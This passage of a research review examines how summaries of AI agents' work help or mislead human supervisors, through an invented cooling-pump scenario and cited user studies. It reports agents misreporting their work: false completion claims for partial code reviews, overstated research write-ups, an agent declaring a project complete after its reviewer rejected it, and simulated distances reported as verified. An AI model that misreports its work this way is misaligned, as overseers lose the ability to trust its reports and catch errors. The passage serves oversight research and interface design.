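This calculation assumes independence, meaning that an item that survives one layer is no more or less likely than any other to survive the next. Suppose a developer tests each of the three layers separately on the same full set of items and finds that each keeps 90%. The share that reaches the operator could be as high as 90%, if all three layers lose the same tenth, or as low as 70%, if each loses a different tenth. If each layer keeps 80%, the share can be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

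If the layers' errors are not independent, summarizing could lose either more or less than independent errors would. Layers that use the same model and similar instructions may overlook the same kinds of item, in which case the later layers lose little more. But one layer can also weaken an item in a way that leads the next to drop it. For example, once "pump B available at 13:20" has been shortened to "pump B available", the next layer may drop it as routine.

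The share of important items that a summary omits can also change from hour to hour. If twelve runs contain 24 important items and the group summary has room for six, it can include at most a quarter of them, however good the model is. More important items arise during a disturbance, so a summary of fixed length omits a larger share.

Summaries are especially likely to lose problems that involve two agents. To discover that agent 7's plan will fail, the model that writes the group summary needs to know both that the plan depends on pump B and what agent 3's note says. Each fact must first pass through two layers of summaries. If each layer keeps each fact 90% of the time, both facts reach the model 66% of the time. If the model then includes the conflict in 90% of those cases, the operator learns of it 59% of the time. If all of these rates are 80% instead, the operator learns of it 33% of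 the time.

An average over all items would hide these losses. If a trace contains 98 routine facts and two important ones, a summary that keeps only the routine facts has kept 98% of the facts. Hildebrandt recommends following individual claims and recording whether later summaries preserve or change them. Tracking important claims this way would show which layer of summaries loses them. Designers could then remove a layer, or have a program copy critical facts directly into the top-level summary.

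### Who writes the summary

The working agent, a separate model or a program with a template can write a run summary. Each tends to make different mistakes:

| Author | What it can leave out | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|
| Working agent | Failed attempts, workarounds and problems it did not notice | Success that it never verified |
| Separate model | Details in long outputs, or which person or agent did something | Inferences presented as facts |
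| Template filled from logs | Reasons, and anything without a field | No new claims, but it can copy wrong or outdated data |

Having the working agent write the report takes little extra work, since it already has the context. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs in 5,115 coding sessions. The average report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so it does not show that the reports were wrong about results.

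Using a separate model to summarize an agent's work avoids having the agent justify its own plan, but the separate model still needs a good procedure. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's explanations of 548 traces of agents answering questions. When the model had to write the explanation directly from the trace, it produced nothing usable for 99 traces, even with up to 20 attempts each, in some cases because the trace was too long. Human evaluators checked 26 of the explanations it did produce and found 46% unfaithful to the trace.

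The same model did much better in a procedure with more stages. The model first listed what the agent had established at each step, with a pointer to the supporting place in the trace. A program then discarded statements with invalid pointers, and the model wrote its explanation from the rest. This procedure produced an explanation every time, and the evaluation found none of 32 explanations unfaithful. However, a statement can have a valid pointer and still be out of date, so agent 7's outdated reading would pass the program's check.

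A template produces the same text from the same log every time, such as "13:20: pump B queried, result: available". *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses fixed rules to build a more elaborate record. It groups each request in a trace with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps the original text and its location. Eight models were tested as monitors, and in most tests they were better at finding important decisions and the evidence for them with this record than with the original material.

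Templates do badly when the meaning depends on several facts. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect rule violations from a short record of a run, such as a list of tool calls compiled by a program. In customer-service runs with detailed logs, the list worked better than a model's account for rules about a single action, such as cancelling a reservation. It did no better than chance for rules that combined several actions, such as a limit on total charges or refunds.

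A run summary can use a template to report times, states and test results, and a model to write explanations, with a label on each part.

### Measured omissions and inventions

The most detailed measurement of what coding agents leave out comes from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They used 4,799 questions about the failures, decisions, risks and other facts in 37 coding tasks. A model tried to answer the same questions from different material:

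| Material | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Structured summary | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| The agent's reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record | Longer still | 92.7% |

The working agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they had the information but left it out of their reports. Some of the questions covered details no supervisor would need, but on a sample that two models both rated as relevant to supervision, the reports still scored 36 percentage points below the full record.

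A report can mention an event but give too little detail to be useful. One report mentioned a test with a fake database program but did not explain that there were two test scripts with different purposes. Two people who examined a sample of the missing information estimated that 55% and 59% of it was mentioned in too little detail, and that 42% and 34% was not mentioned at all. Adding only a mention of an event did not improve the answers, but adding evidence about it raised scores by 19 points. Counting the topics in a summary can therefore make it look more complete than it is.

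Agents' summaries also often contain made-up claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The share of individual claims that were wrong is probably much lower, since a report can contain many claims. In a separate collection of 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated how well the task had gone.

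Such rates depend on whether a model or a person checks the claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model and a person judge the same 99 claims, drawn from those that simple matching rules could not settle. The model accepted 67% of them as supported by the log, and the person accepted 36%. A low error rate may therefore mean only that the checking model accepted claims too easily.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records, and most of the feedback was positive. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. But one invented detail could have affected treatment, because the summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had "moderate".

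*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of 31 calls about heart-attack patients. Here too, raters described more omissions than plain inaccuracies. Two summaries put events in the wrong order. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when a doctor had said it was being considered or was ready to give. A summary of agents' work could likewise report a planned switch to pump B as completed.

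People make mistakes in summaries too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the AI summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. One AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease, but the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well. These results may not apply to agent traces, which can be much longer and consist largely of code and tool output.

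### Separate fields instead of a running narrative

Hildebrandt argues that, for control-room agents, a summary should preserve decisions, open questions, unresolved disagreements, sources, times and stale information as well as a running narrative. It should also separate observations from interpretations and recommendations. "The plant data showed pump B available at 13:20" is an observation, "pump B will be available at 15:00" is an interpretation, and "switch to pump B" is a recommendation. In prose, all three can end up in one sentence and seem equally certain.

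Fields also make some omissions easier to see. An empty box marked "last checked" is conspicuous, while readers rarely notice when a paragraph leaves out the time of the last check. *HSI Architecture* extends the idea to everything agents send to operators, replacing free text with fixed message types such as an alarm interpretation or a trend analysis.

The evidence that fields preserve more information is mixed. In the measurements by Xu and colleagues, the structured summary scored seven points below the agent's reports, although it was less than half as long. Nagarajan and colleagues compared the two forms more directly, using a model to turn each run into either detailed prose or a record with seven fixed sections. Across 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the prose kept this detail together with the action 71% of the time, and the fixed sections did so 30% of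 the time. Training the model to fill in the fixed sections raised their rate to 57%. In one case, the untrained model reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending limit.

How a model fills in the fields seems to matter more than whether the fields exist. Vineis and colleagues had a model complete the same form in two ways and compared 63 completed forms with versions prepared by hand. The forms captured 82% of the required content when the model worked step by step and a program checked its pointers, but 6% when the model filled in the whole form at once. This difference is too large to dismiss, although the model was small and the scoring was strict, counting an entry as an error if one detail was wrong.

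A program can also copy times and readings directly from the log, so that a model doesn't change them by accident when writing the summary. It can also reject a summary that lists fewer purchases than the agent made.

Detailed prose may still be useful as an intermediate record that a model could search for answers while the operator sees only the fields. The accounts in the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues had a target length of about 1,100 tokens each, so reading twelve of them would take about 41 minutes. Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original traces as well, because later checks that rely on the record can't recover a fact it omits.

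### The pump in prose and in fields

At 14:10, a coordinator agent in the invented plant might write this summary:

> Agent 7's plan to switch cooling to pump B at 15:00 is ready for the supervisor's approval. Agent 7 confirmed that the pump was available and expects normal cooling after the switch. Agent 3 is still following maintenance work on the cooling system.

Every sentence is accurate, but the supervisor would probably approve the plan. The summary omits the time of the pump reading, and "maintenance work on the cooling system" no longer identifies pump B. With separate fields, the same information could look like this:

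| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Approve or reject agent 7's plan before 15:00 |
| Decisions so far | Agent 7 chose pump B; no human decision yet |
| Observations and sources | 13:20, plant data: pump B available (agent 7). 13:35, maintenance record: pump B out of service (agent 3) |
| Stale information | Agent 7's 13:20 reading, contradicted at 13:35 |
| Disagreement | The plan requires pump B; the maintenance record shows it out of service |
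| Interpretation | The switch will probably fail if pump B is still out of service at 15:00 (coordinator) |
| Open question | When will pump B return to service? |
| Recommendations | Agent 7: switch to pump B. Coordinator: do not approve until the maintenance crew confirms the pump's state |

If the coordinator never received agent 3's note, it would have no disagreement to report, but the supervisor could still see the time of the pump reading and ask for a new one. The entry under "Disagreement" should then be "none found in agent 7's trace", because "none" alone would suggest the coordinator had also checked the other agents' records.

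## How summaries hide errors from the reader

In the invented plant, a summary with no false sentences could lead the supervisor to approve a plan that would fail. Researchers have tested real readers for the same effect by giving them an agent's work, some of it wrong, and recording whether they noticed the errors. They accepted many wrong results, and a better-organised summary made them faster and more confident without helping them catch more errors.

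*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem most closely. It reports three studies, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser for its user.

### Small errors in a web agent's work

To see how people check an agent with existing tools, the researchers had participants run three tasks at the same time. The screen showed the agent's plan, every action, short summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

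| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The aquarium task compared annual passes with day tickets for two adults and two children who visit four times a year. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants in those attempts noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. If the estimate is $5 too low for one child, the day tickets look $20 cheaper over four visits, and the total doesn't look wrong. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed, one only because they happened to be watching at that moment.

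In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island misled operators in a similar way.

These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them, so they do not show what share of errors people miss. Participants also judged the results by their own standards. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided this was probably good enough.

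### Three summary designs

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people finished agent runs and asked them whether each answer was correct. They prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A cited text explained the answer, with underlined phrases that opened annotated screenshots. A list gave the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests. The full trace was always available.

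With each design, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one:

| Design | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The list did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so each design was only three judgements ahead of the next. The tasks also differed between designs, and some may have been easier. Participants with the list went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text, so some of the list's advantage may come from the extra reading it prompted.

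### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The researchers then built a combined interface that kept the list, added a short cited text, and linked every requirement and assumption to the relevant place in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Original | Combined | Effect size (95% interval) |
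|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is a difference measured in standard deviations, and values around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. The intervals are so wide that the combined interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. It probably saved time, but the interval includes no saving. Only the interval for confidence in wrong answers excludes zero, and it barely does.

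The published averages also fit only one set of counts, in which participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the original interface and the same number with the combined one. The combined interface therefore did not help them catch more errors. The whole rise from 73% to 77% came from two right answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original interface.

The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so an operator who rechecked the accepted answers they felt least sure about would have tended to find the wrong ones. With the combined interface this difference disappeared, so an operator could no longer use their own doubt to find errors. But this finding comes from only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, and a larger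 study could easily change it.

Participants could use the web, and many repeated the agent's task themselves, which may have evened out their accuracy. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Why wrong results look right

When people accepted a wrong answer in the comparison of the three designs, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still get a step wrong. A flowchart of the aquarium task would show the agent looking up ticket prices, looking up pass prices and comparing the two, as a careful person would. The invented youth price would be hidden in the first box. This may be why the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the process, had the lowest detection rate.

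Visible evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed the information they would have relied on themselves. Others checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate.

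A green tick can also mislead, because it looks like the result of an independent check. In the combined interface, the ticks were based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met got a green tick. In the plant, the line "pump B available" would have a tick at 14:10 because of the reading from 13:20. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to people's false confidence, but did not test the ticks separately. They also assigned the ticks by hand, whereas a working product would need a model to do this, and the model would add its own mistakes.

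Readers find it even harder to notice what an agent never looked at. In most failed attempts at the tuna task, the agent did not scroll down to the website's examples of appetizers, yet the resulting list of recipes looked complete. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

Summaries can also hide disagreement. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 68 of the traces (72%) contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, so a summary of the agents' messages would omit it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. In one of these, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A summary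 that kept only the agent's conclusion would present the gyms as verified and omit the doubt.

A status line can also hide errors. The trade publication R&D World describes a research agent that declared its project complete shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. An operator who saw only "complete" would not know about the reviewer or the rejection.

### Confidence in faulty code

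The most common summary of a coding agent's work may be the line "all checks passed". Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how people respond to it. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

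Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first of two rounds, average confidence was 4.1 for missed defects and 4.3 for fixed ones, so it barely indicated whether a participant had missed a defect.

Few of them had simply accepted the passing checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

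| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which felt like checking but could not expose the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty version ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular program.

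People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when people fixed the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. An interface that asks operators for a rating before they approve something would therefore do better to ask about thoroughness than about confidence, and to compare each answer with that person's usual one.

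Detection rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others.

### Reports that claim more than the agent did

In these experiments, the information that would have exposed the error was usually available. Operators are worse off when the agent's report is itself untrue. Yang and colleagues found at least one untrue claim in more than a third of the coding reports they checked.

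In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of untrue report. They asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files would have fitted into the model's working context. A program then checked the log to see which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

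By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| A false claim that the review was complete | 53% |
| No mention of the gap | 28% |
| An admission that the review was incomplete | 20% |

An operator who assumed that a review was complete unless its report mentioned a gap would have been wrong about 622 of 988 reviews, or 63%, if none of the reports on complete reviews mentioned one. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but at least 83% of the incomplete ones still had misleading reports.

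Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had read something from every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew there was more to check. The researchers designed the reviews to be long, with evidence scattered across files, so the rates would probably be lower for simpler work.

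Research agents overstate their results too. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated what they had found. An operator who read only the write-ups could not have told how far the results fell short of the human method.

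Sometimes the software surrounding the agents generates the final answer. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one web-browsing system. In 25 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" anyway. The display should mark such a run as crashed, even if it ends with what looks like an answer.

### Raw traces also hide errors

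There is little evidence that having operators read full traces avoids the false confidence that summaries can create, because people skim long traces. Participants in the aquarium study could see every action, but they found the text wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. Some did not check even when they had doubts. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

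People accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the original interface, which showed the full trace, the same number as with the combined one. Experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also found agent-written code hard to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop looking closely at the steps.

A full trace can even be reassuring. In the comparison of designs, participants liked the original interface least, but those who also ranked the options for checking an answer put it first because of its detail, even though they had missed many errors with it.

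The case against summaries is therefore limited. People did not catch fewer errors with the better summary, but they seem to have lost the doubt that a confusing trace gave them. No study has compared a summary with a trace alone, since the original interface also contained summaries.

### Remedies and their costs

**Listing assumptions.** Participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. For agent 7, the line "assumes that pump B's status has not changed since 13:20" would show the supervisor exactly what to check. The main drawback is time. At the average speeds in the comparison of designs, a supervisor would need 105 minutes to judge one answer from each of twelve agents with the list, and 78 minutes with the cited text. A list also omits any assumptions that its author did not recognise. One participant accepted an answer partly because the listed assumptions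 made sense, so a short, sensible list may create the same false confidence as a sensible process.

Supervisors need to know whether an agent found no evidence for a claim or found evidence against it, because the two cases call for different responses. If agent 7 had found no record of pump B's status, the supervisor would need to look elsewhere, but if the maintenance record contradicts the plan, the supervisor should reject the plan. The combined interface marked the first case with a yellow question mark and the second with a red cross, but the researchers did not measure the effect of these marks separately from the rest of the interface. In the earlier comparison, one participant preferred the list because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other designs gave an impression of confidence.

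A "not found" mark should also show where the agent looked. A program can work this out from the log, as Smyth and colleagues did, and add a line such as "opened 31 of 40 files". This takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the incomplete reviews in their test. The line does not prove that the agent read the files properly, because in 18% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

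**Showing dissent.** Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent model reading the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs. The estimate comes from the model that annotated the traces, and nobody has rerun the tasks to test it. Nor has anyone measured whether operators make better decisions when they see the disagreement. Agents express many harmless doubts, so a summary that included them all would make the important ones hard to find. A more practical summary would show a disagreement only if it is unresolved and affects a pending decision, and would include the evidence on each side.

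After their first three tasks, the participants in the coding study saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and one participant had begun to suspect that the tasks contained traps.

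Seeing the agent fail had a much shorter effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. If it holds, the effect of a single warning would wear off quickly when agents are usually right.

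People are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Designers can counter this with "cognitive forcing", for example by hiding the answer until the person has written down what they expect. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these methods reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The experiment used single recommendations, and neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested the method with agents.

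Most attempts in the coding study went wrong when people checked a great deal without first asking what might be wrong. An interface could prompt that question. Before showing agent 7's plan, for example, it could ask the supervisor what would make a switch to pump B fail. A supervisor who answered "the pump might be out of service" would then look for the time of the last reading. Nobody could do this for hundreds of runs a day, so it makes most sense for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

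## Briefings by role, handovers and the timing of messages

A good summary is of little use if it reaches the wrong person or arrives too late. In the invented plant, the maintenance engineer could probably settle in a minute whether pump B will run at 15:00, but agent 7's request goes to the shift supervisor. Specialist agents can instead report to a coordinator agent, which briefs each person according to their job.

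### Specialists, a reviewer and a coordinator

Hildebrandt's design for nuclear control rooms works this way. It draws on older research about conversation, teams and automation, but it is a design argument without an experiment. *Report 4*, a companion document, applies the design to nine control-room situations, including a shift handover, which it calls thought experiments.

Each agent in the design has a narrow job and a limit on what it may claim:

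| Agent | Job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm monitor | Reports new and changed alarms, with times | Does not guess at the cause |
| Procedure agent | Finds relevant procedures and their conditions | Does not assert that a condition holds without current plant data |
| Conversation listener | Summarises what the human operators discuss | Does not treat a remark as fact |
| Reviewer | Challenges unsupported claims and old readings | Does not raise alarm without evidence |
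| Coordinator | Combines the reports and briefs people | Does not present a disagreement as settled |

Agents need the limits because they drift beyond their jobs. An agent asked for a procedure may also recommend a strategy, and its confident wording can make the recommendation seem more authoritative than it is. Hildebrandt considers a role description in the prompt too weak on its own to prevent this. The software should also restrict which tools an agent can use and where its messages go. Under these rules, agent 7 could describe how to switch pumps, but without a current reading it could not say that pump B was available.

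The specialists work in separate "rooms", which are message channels with their own members, memory and tools. They send short updates to a shared room, where the coordinator combines them. This keeps irrelevant detail out of each agent's context, but it also means agent 3's note about the pump may never leave the maintenance room.

Sending everything to everyone creates too many messages. If twelve agents all reply to one message and then to each other's replies, they produce 12 + 12 × 11 = 144 messages. Hildebrandt's remedies include addressing messages to a particular agent and limiting how many turns each one gets. He also recommends using several agents only where the work divides naturally, for instance into separate streams of information. For a simple question, one agent with good tools is easier to supervise.

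The reviewer is the agent most likely to catch agent 7's mistake, because its job is to look for old readings. But like the judges that raise flags, it needs the maintenance record to catch the mistake, and it may make the same mistakes as agent 7.

### Pass messages

Someone who stays silent in a meeting may agree, have nothing to add, or not have heard the question. With agents, it can be impossible to tell these apart, because an agent that has crashed or become very slow may still appear on the list of participants. The others may then treat its silence as agreement.

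Hildebrandt proposes that an agent with nothing to contribute should send a "pass" with a reason, such as having no relevant update, lacking enough evidence, or considering the question outside its role. The software logs the pass but does not forward it in a way that triggers more replies.

Suppose that at 13:40 the coordinator asks agent 7 whether the loss of pump B affects its work. The log could then contain any of these entries:

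| Log entry | What probably happened | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass: outside my role | Agent 7 left the question to others | Find out which agent covers it |
| Pass: no effect on my plan | Agent 7 misjudged the message | Have the reviewer compare the plan with the message |
| No reply within two minutes | Agent 7 crashed or is overloaded | Ask again or restart it |
| Message not delivered | The routing failed | Repair the routing and resend |

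Without pass messages, all four would look the same. But a pass proves only that the agent responded, and agents can pass too often. If every agent passes on a question, nobody has dealt with it, even though each may have a sensible reason. A simple program could detect this and send the question to a person.

### Three briefings from one situation

At 14:10, the coordinator has agent 7's plan, agent 3's note and an objection from the reviewer agent. It could brief three people as follows:

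| Reader | Briefing |
|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | Do not approve agent 7's plan yet. It switches cooling to pump B at 15:00, but the pump has been out of service since 13:35. The maintenance engineer has a question about when it will return. Your decision is due before 15:00. |
| Maintenance engineer | Operations may want to start pump B at 15:00. Your crew took it out of service at 13:35. When will it be ready to run, and does it need a test first? The supervisor needs your answer by 14:40. |
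| Safety reviewer | Agent 7's plan relies on a pump reading from 13:20. Agent 3 recorded the pump's removal at 13:35, and agent 7 did not check again. The reviewer agent's objection is still open. No person has approved the plan. Nobody has checked whether other plans use pump B. |

The safety reviewer here is a person who examines how decisions are made, so their briefing gives the history of the mistake. The supervisor needs to know the deadline more than the history, and the engineer needs a question to answer.

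All three briefings are accurate, but each gives its reader a different part of the information. Suppose the engineer replies that pump B will be back at 14:50 and then needs a half-hour test. The coordinator tells the supervisor that the pump returns at 14:50 but leaves out the test as a maintenance detail. Given the information they have, the supervisor reasonably approves the plan, and the engineer reasonably assumes that the supervisor knows about the test.

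Some important information may reach nobody. If each of the three briefings includes an important item 60% of the time, and the selections are independent, about 6% of important items appear in no briefing and only 22% appear in all three. But the same coordinator makes all three selections, so an item it underrates for one reader may be missing for the others too. In the worst case, 40% of important items would appear in no briefing.

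Hildebrandt proposes that agents reconcile their accounts at regular intervals and produce one integrated summary. *Governing the Transition to Action*, a framework for AI support in air traffic control, also lists coherence between agents as one of its ten requirements. An easier addition would be to put the same few lines at the top of every briefing, covering pending decisions, their deadlines and any open condition. In the example, "pump B: back 14:50, test until 15:20" would then reach everyone.

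### When the coordinator fails

If one of twelve specialists stops, the briefings lose one part, but if the coordinator stops, everybody loses their briefing and will notice. A coordinator that keeps writing fluent briefings after losing contact with agent 3 is more dangerous. Hildebrandt also warns that a coordinator may play down a minority objection or summarise two inconsistent analyses as compatible.

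It seems better to give people information that doesn't pass through the coordinator than to run a second coordinator, which would double the reading and might repeat the first one's mistakes. The overview display can take its data directly from the logs, and the reviewer agent can send unresolved objections directly to the supervisor. Each briefing can also list when the coordinator last heard from each agent, so that the supervisor sees "agent 3: no contact since 12:50" even when the rest of the briefing sounds confident.

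### Catching up after an absence

A supervisor who has been away for an hour should not have to read the conversation from the beginning. Hildebrandt suggests letting people ask the system questions instead. For a supervisor who left at 13:15 and returned at 14:10, the most useful ones might be:

| Question | Answer | How the system can find it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Pump B went out of service at 13:35, and agent 7 finished a plan at 14:10 | Compare the records from 13:15 with the current ones |
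| What is disputed? | Whether pump B can run at 15:00 | Have a model compare the agents' claims |
| What is stale? | Agent 7's pump reading from 13:20 | Compare each reading with later records |
| What needs my decision? | Agent 7's plan, before 15:00 | List open requests and their deadlines |

A program can answer most of these questions from the logs, but finding disagreements usually takes a model, which may miss some. Hildebrandt also asks what the agents have deliberately ignored as out of scope. This question is valuable because a returning person would otherwise have no reason to think of it.

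Experiments support listing changes explicitly. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* reviews two in which people watched aircraft on a simulated naval map and reported potentially threatening changes, such as a turn towards their own ship. Interruptions regularly took them away from the map for up to two minutes. In the first experiment, people who had only the map identified 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task.

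The researchers' tool listed each change in a table with its time, the aircraft and a short description. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. On a crowded map, the tool improved people's speed by 80% compared with the map alone. Red circles around the changed aircraft did not help when added to a plain list that was not linked to the map.

The second experiment compared the tool with instant replay, which many people expect to work well. St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, divided 35 participants among five displays:

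| Display | Changes detected | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | 60% | 23 seconds to report a change after an interruption |
| Replay at 20 times normal speed | 60% | 32 seconds to report a change after an interruption |
| Replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% | More misses than with marks on the live map |
| Changes marked on the live map | Few misses | Most mistakes about what had changed |
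| Linked list of changes | 100% | 10 seconds to report a change after an interruption |

Plain replay was worse than no aid because it took time and people still had to spot the changes themselves. They still used it more than 30 times per 15-minute session. Scrolling through an agent's trace has a similar appeal because it shows everything in order, but it probably has a similar weakness.

The list got its perfect score in an experiment where the computer detected every change that participants had to report and the list included them all. The result therefore applies only to displaying changes that a program has already found. A program can easily detect that a pump's status or a file has changed, but detecting that an agent has begun to interpret its task differently is much harder. People who trust an incomplete list may also stop looking for anything that isn't on it.

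The benefit also seems to depend on what else people have to do. In a later air-warfare simulation, where detecting changes was only one of several jobs, the tool made operators more likely to miss changes. People who supervise many agents usually have several jobs too. A list may therefore help most just after an absence, when catching up is the operator's main task.

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that showing new messages from team members immediately and hiding older ones worked better for people returning from an interruption than making them open each message. For normal monitoring, the paper recommends a quieter list at the side of the screen, because pop-ups and markers can hide the situation being monitored.

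### Handing over to another person

At a shift change, the incoming supervisor has no earlier picture to update. Hospitals have the same problem when one doctor takes over another's patients, and many now use a fixed format called I-PASS. For agent 7, an I-PASS handover could look like this:

| Element | In the plant |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent, decision due before 15:00 |
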